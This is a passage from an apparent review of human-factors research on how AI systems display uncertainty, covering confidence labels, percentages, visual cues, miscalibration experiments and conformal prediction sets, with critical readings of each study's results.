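A system can also keep weak evidence from influencing its explanations. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compared this approach with displaying the uncertainty. Participants recruited online acted as winery inspectors and had to accept any wine with a quality score above 50 out of 100. A program predicted the score from five chemical measurements, two of which were imprecise. Its explanation listed how many points each measurement added or subtracted.

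The "show" version put a margin of error beside each of these contributions. The "suppress" version recalculated them to rely less on the imprecise measurements. The explanation is a weighted sum of the measurements, fitted to match the program's predictions for similar wines. The researchers chose the weights w to minimise

(mismatch with the program's predictions) + λ × Σ(σw)²

Here σ is the imprecision of each measurement and λ sets how strongly to penalise it. A large weight on an imprecise measurement increases the penalty, so the fitting process moves some of that weight to the others. In one example, the contribution of alcohol fell from +2.5 to +1.3. Suppression still left some uncertainty visible, because every version displayed the margins of error for the measurements and the final score, and users could switch back to the original explanation.

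The analysis covered 131 people, who each judged 15 wines with one version and 15 with another. Those who saw the extra margins of error took about 18.3 seconds per wine, compared with 15.3 seconds for the ordinary explanation, and their decisions were no better. With suppression, people took no longer than with the ordinary explanation, made about 13.9 correct decisions out of 15 compared with 12.6, and trusted the program more. Combining both methods, with margins of error beside the suppressed contributions, raised trust by a similar amount and did not slow people down.

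The program was never wrong in this experiment, which limits the support these results seem to give to hiding doubt. Wang and colleagues had selected wines for which its prediction fell on the correct side of 50, although they told participants that it could make mistakes. Anyone who followed it every time would have scored 15 out of 15, so doubting it could only lower a participant's score, and the experiment could not detect over-reliance. If the program had been wrong about some of these borderline wines, the version that drew people closer to its predictions might have produced more errors.

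Suppression can also make an explanation less sound, in the sense used in the song recommender study. The recalculated explanation plays down the alcohol measurement, but the program's prediction still depends on it as much as before. The researchers acknowledge that some users may wrongly conclude that such a measurement hardly matters. One participant said in an interview that the version showing margins of error beside the suppressed contributions was more helpful, but trusted it less because it made clear that the machine could be wrong. Lower trust may be the right response to a program with imprecise inputs.

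The effect of showing uncertainty also varied with how well people said they tolerated it. When the margins of error were visible, more tolerant people's scores differed from the program's by about 2.1 points, and less tolerant people's by about 3.6. The less tolerant group was also much more confident in its decisions with suppression than with the ordinary explanation. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and because the program was always right, the analysis can't show which group had better judgement.

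### A car somewhere ahead in the fog

People in the alarm and wine experiments judged something that was not changing. On a road, a system that waits until it is certain also gives the driver less time to react. Driessen (2019) studied this in a master's thesis, *Feeling Uncertain*, and Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020) published a fuller analysis under the same title. Fourteen people drove in a simulator wearing a belt with 16 small vibrating motors. The belt vibrated on the side another vehicle was approaching from, and more strongly as a collision came closer.

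Participants drove at 120 km/h on a two-lane motorway at night, in fog that limited visibility to about 33 metres. In one condition, the car's sensors worked perfectly, and the belt indicated the lane of any vehicle on course to collide within nine seconds. In the other two conditions, the road ran through a tunnel, and the sensors could identify a vehicle's lane only within 33 metres. Beyond that, they could detect only whether a vehicle was approaching from the front or the rear.

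The certain-only belt did not vibrate until the system had identified the vehicle's lane. The uncertain signal began nine seconds ahead, sweeping back and forth across the part of the belt that covered both lanes, and settled on one lane when the vehicle came within 33 metres. In the terms used here, the sweeping vibration is a coarse report that a vehicle is ahead in an unknown lane.

The researchers measured safety by recording the shortest time to collision each time a driver caught up with a slower car in the right-hand lane. Time to collision is how long it would take two vehicles to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

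| Belt | What the driver felt before the car was within 33 m | Average lowest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain-only | Nothing | 1.24 s |
| Uncertain signal | A vibration sweeping across both lanes | 2.59 s |
| Fully certain system | A vibration for the exact lane | 3.92 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. Drivers also reported a lower workload with the uncertain signal than with the certain-only belt, and rated it more useful and more satisfying. They looked in their mirrors more when a vehicle came from behind. They drove more safely with the fully certain system than with the uncertain signal, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

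The uncertain signal also came earlier than the certain-only belt's signal, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of an earlier warning. The slower cars were travelling at 80 km/h, so a driver at 120 km/h closed on them at about 11 metres per second. At 33 metres, a collision was about three seconds away. The uncertain signal started nine seconds before a collision, at about 100 metres, which gave drivers up to six more seconds to brake or change lanes. The certain-only signal began at roughly the distance where drivers could see the car for themselves.

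For a designer choosing between these two belts, the extra time is an advantage, because waiting for certainty causes the delay. But the experiment can't show that drivers benefited from learning that the lane was uncertain. A plain early vibration for "front" or "rear", with no sweeping pattern, might have worked just as well. The other comparison is cleaner, because the uncertain signal and the fully certain one both started at nine seconds and the traffic was the same. The further gain of 1.33 seconds therefore probably comes from knowing the lane, although only one of the two roads ran through a tunnel.

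Every signal in the experiment also came from a real vehicle, so the system was always right that something was approaching, although it could not identify the lane. The result supports coarse reports that are reliably true, but it does not show how drivers would respond to early signals that were often false. After enough false signals, drivers might have started to ignore the belt, as many participants did with the alarms in the chemical plant.

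In the experiment's light-rain condition, the sensors had the same limits as in the tunnel, but drivers could see the other vehicles clearly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the uncertain signal 0.16 for usefulness and −0.04 for satisfaction, compared with 1.37 and 0.62 in the fog. The signal did not appear to disturb them, but they had little use for it. This fits the reporting rule, since B is small when a true report tells users what they already know.

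The sample was small, and 13 of the 14 drivers were men. The researchers also note that dangerous encounters came in quick succession, unlike in ordinary driving. Two drivers said they would never go that fast in such fog. Another would have liked a belt like this but expected it to tempt them to drive faster, which could offset some of the safety gain. One driver found the signal very intuitive, while another could not tell whether it was meant to convey uncertainty or was just impossible to interpret.

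### Why silence is ambiguous

If the certain-only belt did not vibrate in the tunnel, either no vehicle was on course to collide within nine seconds, or one was and the system did not yet know its lane. Drivers should respond to these situations differently, but both felt the same, as would a broken belt.

Driessen describes a further problem with a system that stays quiet when it judges that the driver has already seen a hazard. The driver could not tell whether the system had found no danger or decided that a warning was unnecessary. Krüger and colleagues repeat this concern and leave it as a challenge for future designs. Staying quiet is still an attractive idea, given how little drivers gained from the signals in the rain.

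People tend to treat the absence of an alarm as good news. In Manzey and colleagues' first chemical plant experiment, the researchers told everyone how reliable the lights were, yet four of the five groups intervened less than 10% of the time on average when the light was green. The fifth group, whose green lights were right only 41% of the time, intervened more often. A green light is an explicit message that all is well, so people may be warier of a blank screen, but neither prompts them to check.

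How much silence should reassure people depends on how often the system would have reported a real problem. Suppose the underwater vehicle makes 100 unexplained ascents, five of them caused by faults. Suppose also that under a certain-only policy with a threshold of 0.80, the software reports two of these faults and raises no false alarms. The operator gets no fault report for the other 98 ascents, three of which are caused by faults, and will miss those three if they take silence to mean that all is well. Silence lowers the probability of a fault only from 5% to about 3%, which is still above the 2% at which the operator should check the vehicle.

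Silence is therefore harmless only if users behave as they would without the system. Once they rely on it to warn them, they check less themselves, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did, and its silence can leave them worse off than they would be with no system.

Designers can remove part of the ambiguity by having the system state explicitly that it is abstaining, which users are less likely to mistake for an all-clear. But an abstention still doesn't tell the vehicle's operator the most useful fact, which is whether a fault is possible. The message would be the same whether the software gave a fault a 5% probability or had ruled it out. "Reason uncertain, possible fault (5%)" is hardly longer and gives the operator a reason to check.

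## Words, numbers and images for a degree of confidence

The message "possible fault (5%)" expresses doubt in both a word and a number. A designer could instead show a blurred warning icon with no text. Operators may judge the fault more or less likely depending on which form they see, even though the software's estimate is the same.

Some signals of confidence are explicit, such as the phrases "I am 60% sure" and "medium confidence". Others are implicit. They change how the claim itself looks, for example by blurring a picture, and the user has to infer the doubt. An implicit signal takes no extra reading, but the user has to know that blur stands for uncertainty and not for distance or a dirty camera lens.

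### Verbal labels

Words are quick to read, but people disagree about what they mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* asked avalanche forecasters and users of forecasts in Scotland to put numbers on terms such as "likely". The users' answers for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Of the 19 forecasters, 10 put it at 50% or less, and one took "triggering is likely" to mean avalanches on 8 slopes out of 100. Some may have felt that even a 10% chance of an avalanche is high. The two groups' average answers were close, so a designer who checked only the averages would have missed the disagreement.

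Medical terms show a similar spread. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies covering 145 terms. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10% and "very likely" to mean 84%, but answers varied a lot within and between studies. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that each person is fairly consistent and that the differences lie between people. But other studies have found that one person's reading can also shift with context, such as how common the event seems. An operator might therefore take "likely" to mean one number for a position fix and another for a fault.

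Several organisations have tried to standardise what words such as "likely" mean. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three of their scales. "Likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the United Nations climate panel and 60–90% for NATO. An event with a probability of 97% is still "likely" on the climate panel's scale, but "extremely likely" on the food authority's.

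The food authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving readers the climate panel's conversion table only slightly reduced the mismatch between what writers meant and what readers understood. Readers tended to take high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that people often ignore such tables. One format tested in its experiment with 924 people puts the range directly after the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", so that readers don't have to look it up.

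In informal feedback, users of MIRIAM, a chat interface for underwater vehicles, worried that hedges might lower confidence in the system. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues concluded that hedges, although common in weather reports, might not suit highly critical situations. This evidence is weak because they did not report how many users gave the feedback or compare hedged with unhedged messages.

Labels such as MIRIAM's "medium confidence" avoid hedging, but researchers disagree about the range each label covers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another. Chatbots that hedge in prose usually have no defined scale.

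### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage makes clear what the system is claiming, but people don't weigh all percentages at face value. Prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, describes the distortion with a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it carries in a decision, and γ sets the amount of distortion, with 1 meaning none. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. At that value, a stated 90% carries a weight of about 0.79, and a stated 5% carries about 0.11. An operator who reads "possible fault (5%)" might react as though the chance were twice as high.

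Nizri and colleagues tried to correct for the way people distort probabilities by changing the number on the screen. If people treat 90% as 80%, the program displays 90% when the true probability is 80%. They tested this with 150 people who used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the adjusted numbers more closely than ordinary calibrated ones, but trust ratings did not differ.

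Nizri and colleagues measured only how closely people followed a prediction, and following it more closely does not necessarily lead to better decisions. The adjusted display is also deliberately miscalibrated. A user who kept a record would find that its 90% statements came true about 80% of the time, and might reasonably stop believing them.

Frequencies express a probability as a count, such as "5 of 100 ascents like this one come from a fault". Unlike a bare percentage, this wording tells the reader which cases the number refers to. Researchers have recommended frequencies since the 2000s because many people find probabilities hard to interpret. However, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) describes the evidence that frequencies work better than percentages as inconclusive.

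Designers can also draw probability as a frequency with a quantile dotplot, which shows the range of possible outcomes as equally likely dots. A user can estimate a risk by counting the dots beyond some limit. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) compared these plots with smooth curves and probability bars in two experiments with 601 people. The experiments measured people's judgements of probability separately from their decisions, because someone can read a probability correctly and still act on it badly. A format that helps users read probabilities correctly may therefore not improve their decisions.

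### Blur, colour and transparency

Finger and Bisantz tested an implicit signal of uncertainty in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002). Participants watched a simulated radar screen and decided whether each contact was hostile or friendly. The researchers showed uncertainty by degrading the contact's icon or blending the hostile and friendly icons. They first checked that people could order such icons from more to less certain. They then compared three displays: degraded icons with a written probability, clear icons with a written probability, and degraded icons alone.

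People who saw only the degraded icons did as well as the other groups on every measure and better on some, so the more precise number was apparently unnecessary for this task. But the task suited pictures unusually well, because each contact had only two possible identities and an icon can be drawn partway between them. There is no obvious way to blend a position fix, a move to safe depth, an obstacle and a fault into one readable picture.

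A later series of experiments, *Displaying uncertainty*, compared blurred and coloured icons with phrases and numbers. The format made little difference to performance, but people did better when the display distinguished more levels of probability. Unlike the avalanche forecasters, participants also largely agreed on which probabilities each sign stood for.

Markus and colleagues found a case where the number of levels probably did matter. They asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI system had ranked. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the system ranked the correct reply second.

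| Email | Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| B | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In email A, the correct reply had a red light, which probably put some people off. In email B, both replies had the same yellow light, so people had to choose for themselves. Those who saw numbers could take the higher one, and a third of them got it wrong. The effect of the colour code thus depended on where its boundaries fell. The result is tentative because the groups also differed, for reasons the researchers could not explain, on an email that the system had ranked correctly. None of the differences would remain significant after a strict correction for the nine comparisons. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

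Hue also has no natural order, so users have to learn that red is worse than yellow. Some users cannot tell red from green. These problems also arise when designers colour a car's predicted path by confidence. Transparency, like blur, does have an order, because an icon can fade steadily as confidence falls. However, a faded icon is easy to overlook. A fault with a 5% probability would be almost invisible, although it is the explanation the operator most needs to notice.

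### Confidence levels in an everyday task

*The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information* (Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn, 2016) reports a lab study at the University of Southampton that tested whether people use an autonomous system more when it shows its confidence. The 60 participants had half an hour to complete up to 30 tasks of two kinds. They could correct the grammar of a text by hand, or take a manuscript that a software agent had already transcribed and either review it for mistakes or accept it without looking.

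Half the participants saw the agent's confidence in each transcription, from very low to very high, with a stronger row colour for higher confidence. The other half saw no confidence information. Pay also varied, making six groups of ten. Some received a flat £6, some earned more for correct agent tasks (50p against 20p), and some earned more for correct manual tasks.

| Pay | Agent tasks completed without confidence shown | Agent tasks completed with confidence shown |
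|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 50 | 94 |
| More for agent tasks | 184 | 194 |
| More for manual tasks | 28 | 66 |

People who saw the confidence levels devoted a significantly larger share of their work to agent tasks and accepted more transcriptions unseen. On average, 55% of the transcriptions they accepted unseen had very high confidence and another 30% had high confidence.

But they did not get more tasks right, earn more money or finish faster. Verame and colleagues suggest that people may have wasted the time they saved, and some said in interviews that they preferred the more challenging tasks. With ten people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest improvement. The researchers recommend displaying confidence to encourage people to use autonomous systems. Their results support that, but do not show that people who use a system more are better off.

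The confidence levels in this study were reliable, though the researchers note that this is not always the case. Even so, 13 of the 30 people who saw them ignored them, mostly because they distrusted similar software.

### When a number can improve a decision

Suppose a user can either accept a system's answer or keep their own, and each is right 75% of the time. The system is well calibrated, and it states 60% confidence in half the cases and 90% in the other half. Without the stated confidence, the user has no basis for choosing and will be right 75% of the time. If they see it, they can keep their own answer when the system states 60% and accept the system's when it states 90%, which makes them right in 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 90% = 82.5% of cases.

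This works only because the user is still right 75% of the time in cases that are hard for the system. If the same cases are hard for both, and the user is right only 55% of the time when the system displays 60%, the user should accept the system's answer at both levels, so displaying the number doesn't change the decision. Nizri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which displayed confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve their joint decisions with the system. Whether displayed confidence improves those decisions depends partly on whether people have enough knowledge that the system lacks to make up for its errors.

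An exception is when the user can do more than accept or reject an answer. For example, an operator who reads "possible fault (5%)" can run a check.

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, varied both the system's confidence and the person's in an experiment at the University of Edinburgh. People recruited online predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, saw the system's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The paper reports 120 participants in its abstract but 112 in its methods section. The system was right in 75% of the chosen cases, about as often as people were on their own.

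Each of four groups saw more information than the one before:

| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | The program's prediction |
| 2 | The prediction and its probability |
| 3 | All of that, plus how often the program correctly identifies high and low earners |
| 4 | All of that, plus charts of which facts about the person mattered most |

After 12 practice cases that came with the true answers, everyone judged 16 more. The researchers had chosen these so that both the person and the program tended to be sure in four cases, neither did in four, only the person did in four, and only the program did in four.

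With the program's help, groups 2, 3 and 4 were significantly more accurate than the program alone, and group 1 was not. This difference may not be due to showing a probability, because groups 3 and 4 were already more accurate before they saw any advice and did not improve significantly on their first answers. Groups 1 and 2 did improve, even though group 1 saw no probability. The charts shown to group 4 helped people understand how the program worked but did not make their predictions more accurate.

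In every group except group 3, the gains came mainly when the person was unsure and the program was confident. This fits the argument above, since confident advice is most useful to someone who has little reason to prefer a different answer. When the person was confident and the program was not, accuracy barely changed, because people mostly kept their own answers. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly, and the fall was significant in group 4. The researchers suspect that the charts and high confidence together led to some over-reliance.

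How much people said they relied on the program also depended more on their own confidence than on the program's. They reported relying on it about 13% less when they felt sure, but only about 5% more when the program's confidence was high. Only group 2 clearly adjusted its reliance to the displayed probability, by about 19%.

Other work also suggests that users do not respond uniformly to displayed confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that in breast cancer care, low displayed confidence significantly reduced trust and agreement and slowed diagnosis, while high confidence raised trust only slightly. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the system's answer, and how much it mattered depended on the quality of the system's explanations.

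People may also overrate what they know. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the answers of a system they had been told was about 76% accurate. They would probably have done far better by accepting every answer. The more confident they were at the start, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer.

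### When the number is wrong

Suppose the underwater vehicle's software gives 100 explanations marked "90%", but only 70 are right. The operator, working from the map and the mission plan, would be right in 80 of these cases. Because 90% is higher than 80%, the operator reasonably accepts the software's explanation every time and is right 70 times. If the display had shown the accurate figure of 70%, the operator would have relied on their own judgement and been right 80 times.

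A false confidence figure does harm even if the operator has no view of their own. Suppose the operator loses 1 unit by checking an explanation and 5 by acting on a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 90%, the expected loss from not checking is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units, so checking seems wasteful. But only 70% of the explanations are right, so the real expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units. Over the 100 explanations, the operator loses 150 units by skipping the checks and would have lost 100 by making them all.

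The operator would not discover the problem quickly. About three of the first ten explanations would be wrong, but a system that really is right 90% of the time makes three or more errors in ten about 7% of the time. The operator also has to find out which explanations were wrong, and on many missions nobody tells them.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured what happens when people get no such feedback. They asked 126 people which of three cities was in a photograph, then showed them an AI system's suggestion and let them change their answer. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence differed between groups.

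| Average displayed confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When the system's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about two fifths of the benefit. The overconfident system led them to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice. Only 26% of those using the overconfident system and 29% of those using the underconfident one noticed anything wrong.

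In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the system was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognised the problem. But many came to distrust the system's answers as well and rejected more of the correct ones, instead of mentally correcting the confidence figure. Their results were no better overall, so warning users is a poor substitute for correcting the confidence the system displays.

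Fregosi and colleagues found a larger effect with verbal labels. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI system that was right half the time and described its confidence as high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the answer and by 2 when it did not. People also rated the advice as more useful when the system sounded confident.

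These figures overstate the harm of ordinary miscalibration. Fregosi and colleagues counted an answer as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, but a well-calibrated system will sometimes produce both. Their experiment shows what happens when the confidence given for an answer is misleading. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

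With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a misleading confidence scale. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge, across 50 rounds, whether an AI system had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the system's displayed confidence was the only useful clue. After each round, participants learned whether they had been right. With an overconfident system, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, and it rose about as high with an underconfident one.

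The researchers modelled this learning as a change in how people translate the displayed confidence c into a belief v about the chance that the system is right:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The term b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. At c = 50% the last term is zero, so the belief depends only on b. People facing the overconfident system began with b at 0.62, so they took "50%" to mean about a 65% chance that the system was right. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9, and they took "50%" to mean about a 13% chance.

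When higher confidence meant that the system was less likely to be right, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The task was easier than most real ones because participants got immediate feedback every time and the system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly once they knew how to read it.

Better calibration does not always change what people do. In their rain and loan experiments, Nizri and colleagues also compared ordinary calibrated predictions with uncalibrated ones and found almost no difference in trust or in how closely decisions followed the predictions. The uncalibrated programs were off by only about 9 and 6 percentage points on average, so calibration had little to correct.

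Some researchers have argued for deliberately distorting the confidence a system shows. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating a system's confidence improved people's accuracy. This can work when people underuse good advice, but it would also make them more likely to accept the system's mistakes.

Displayed confidence can also change users' confidence in themselves, which moved towards the AI system's displayed confidence in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026) used this kind of influence in an experiment. In it, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer, then practised with a program that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked without it. One group saw the program's original probabilities, which were too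 cautious for its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the program's verdicts.

Only the group with the overcautious display became better calibrated. Its average calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. These participants learned to give less extreme estimates, but they did not become better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. An overcautious display may therefore be useful in training, even though the city photograph experiment suggests it would make people reject good advice on the job. The novices never had to decide whether to accept advice, because they saw the program's prediction only after giving their own estimate.

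## Lists and sets of alternative answers

A system can be nearly certain that one of two things is true without being certain of either. For the spiralling underwater vehicle, neither a position fix (0.50) nor a move to safe depth (0.35) passes a reporting threshold of 0.80. But the two probabilities add up to 0.85, so even a system that reports only what it is sure of could show "the vehicle is coming up for a position fix or moving to a safe depth".

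This sentence works like the coarse report "on purpose", but "or" is more flexible because designers don't need a word that covers exactly the right alternatives. However, the sentence doesn't show how the probability is divided among them. The operator would read the same sentence if the position fix had a probability of 0.84 and the move to safe depth only 0.01.

Adding the numbers also works only if they behave like probabilities. The scores neural networks give their answers often don't, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Two answers whose scores add up to 0.85 may include the right one much less than 85% of the time, so designers need another way to make a set reliable.

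### Fixed lists and conformal sets

The simplest approach is a top-k list, which always shows the k answers with the highest scores. With k = 2, the operator sees two explanations, the position fix and the move to safe depth, and would still see two if the position fix rose to 0.97. So the length of the list doesn't show how sure the system is. Designers also have to measure afterwards how often the list contains the right answer, a rate known as its coverage.

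With conformal prediction, designers choose the coverage first and let the size of the set vary from case to case. Suppose they want 90% coverage and have 19 records that were not in the software's training data, each of a past ascent with a confirmed cause. The most common version of the method has three steps.

1. For each past ascent, subtract from 1 the probability that the software gave to the true explanation. A probability of 0.90 gives a score of 0.10, and a probability of 0.12 gives a score of 0.88.
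2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the threshold. With n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, it is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are 0.64, 0.70 and 0.88, the 18th of the 19 is 0.70.
3. For a new ascent, score every possible explanation in the same way and keep each one that scores 0.70 or less.

| Explanation | Probability | Score | In the set? |
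|---|---|---|---|
| Position fix | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Move to safe depth | 0.35 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Obstacle | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Fault | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The operator sees two explanations. If confidence in the position fix later rises to 0.90, the set shrinks to that explanation alone.

If the new ascent comes from the same conditions as the 19 past ones, the score of its true explanation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. In 18 of those 20 places, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true explanation 90% of the time.

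This argument doesn't require the software's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the sets keep their coverage but tend to get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on programs that screen images of the retina for disease. In the worst case, sets based on a program's raw scores almost never contained the true answer, and conformal prediction brought coverage close to the target.

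Higher coverage also tends to make sets longer, and it requires more data. For 99% coverage, the formula uses the 20th score, but there are only 19, so the method includes every explanation. Designers would need at least 99 past ascents before a 99% set could leave anything out.

### What 90% coverage means for one case

The 90% is an average over many ascents, and coverage can be much lower in some conditions than in others. Suppose 90 of every 100 ascents take place in calm water and 10 in a strong current. If the set contains the true explanation in 86 of the calm ascents and 4 of the others, overall coverage is 90%. But when the vehicle is in a strong current, the operator still reads "90%" even though the set omits the true explanation in 6 of 10 such ascents.

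Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that a particular 95% set has a 95% chance of containing the right answer, though it is easy to read the sets that way. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, concludes that a patient whose 95% set contains diseases B and D has one of the two with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, and they criticise papers that call the sets "personalized". Designers can aim for 90% coverage within groups they name in advance, such as calm and rough water, but this takes more data.

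The label can also differ from the software's own confidence. Suppose the software gives the position fix a probability of 0.72 and every other explanation less than 0.30. The set contains only the position fix and still carries the 90% label. If all four explanations have a probability of 0.25, each scores 0.75 and the set is empty, even though the software is as uncertain as it can be. An operator might think the software has nothing to report. Other scoring rules add up probabilities from the most likely answer downwards, so the length of the set better reflects how difficult the case is. RAPS, a popular rule of this kind, also penalises long sets.

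Even the average is only approximate when there are few past cases. With 19 ascents, the long-run coverage of the resulting sets typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points, whereas with 1,900 it is usually off by less than one. For this reason, *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) considers the method valuable only when there are enough past cases. The guarantee also fails if conditions change, for example if the operator sends the vehicle to a new site.

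A more serious problem for the vehicle's operator is that this standard form of conformal prediction treats all missed answers as equally bad. The set leaves out the fault, although its 5% probability is well above the 2% at which the operator should check the vehicle. Hullman and colleagues describe a result showing that the best policy for a very cautious user is to consider the worst outcome of each action across the answers in the set, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Even an operator who followed this policy would skip the check, because neither explanation in the set calls for one.

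Users may well rely on sets to rule out possibilities. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using them to rule out critical conditions that would make a treatment risky. A designer could protect such users by always adding to the set any hypothesis whose probability passes the reporting threshold for that hypothesis, as in "position fix or move to safe depth; fault not ruled out (5%)".

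### Trials with people

A set helps only if the user can pick the right answer from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users. An expert recognises the right answer whenever the set contains it, and so is right as often as the coverage allows. A guesser picks a member at random, and so is right at a rate of

coverage ÷ number of answers in the set

Suppose a system gives five possible answers, and the right one is among them 95% of the time. An expert who always recognizes the right answer when it is listed will be right 95% of the time, while someone who picks at random will be right 19% of the time. If the system's single best guess is right 80% of the time, the expert should prefer the set and the guesser should prefer the best guess. Most people's ability to pick out the right answer is somewhere between these two.

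*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They chose from 10 or 20 possible answers. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The sets had almost the same coverage as the lists, meaning they included the correct answer about as often. The researchers told participants the coverage but did not show them the model's scores or ranking.

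People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with top-three lists in all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists. People were also more accurate with top-three lists than with no help, though not significantly for photographs. Neither kind of help consistently made people faster.

Since coverage was nearly equal, the sets' advantage came from their length. They contained 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average and helped most when they contained only one. In a follow-up with 50 more people, the researchers made the emotion sets slightly longer without changing the model or the target coverage. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets contained a single answer. The trial supports showing one answer when the system is sure and several when it is not.

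The study doesn't show that sets are better than a best guess, because no group saw the best guess alone. In the emotion task, the model's first answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it than they did with the sets. The sets contained the right emotion 91.8% of the time. To match the model, people would have had to pick the right emotion in 73% of those cases (0.672 ÷ 0.918), and they managed at most 64%. The model alone was also more accurate than people with sets in the names task. In the photograph task, people were more accurate than the model even without help.

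Sets could also pass on the model's weaknesses to users. The model was poor at recognising certain objects, such as bandages and batteries, and people who saw its sets tended to do worse on these than people who had no help.

### When the best guess is unreliable

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the participants had no help. Each of the others saw either the model's best guess with its score, its ten best guesses with their scores, or a conformal set without scores. Four of each person's images were ordinary photographs. The researchers had distorted the other 12 with effects, such as blur or frost, that were absent from the model's training data.

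The table shows how often people chose the right label, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model of the responses. Images count as easy or hard according to how well the image classifier did on them.

| Images | Average length of set | Best guess | Ten guesses | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, ordinary | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
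| Hard, distorted | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

When the classifier's first answer was right, alternatives only hindered people. It was right for all the easy distorted images, and people did best on these when shown that answer alone. For the hard images, the first answer was usually wrong, and people did better with sets. The advantage is less certain for ordinary images than for distorted ones, because the ranges of plausible values overlapped.

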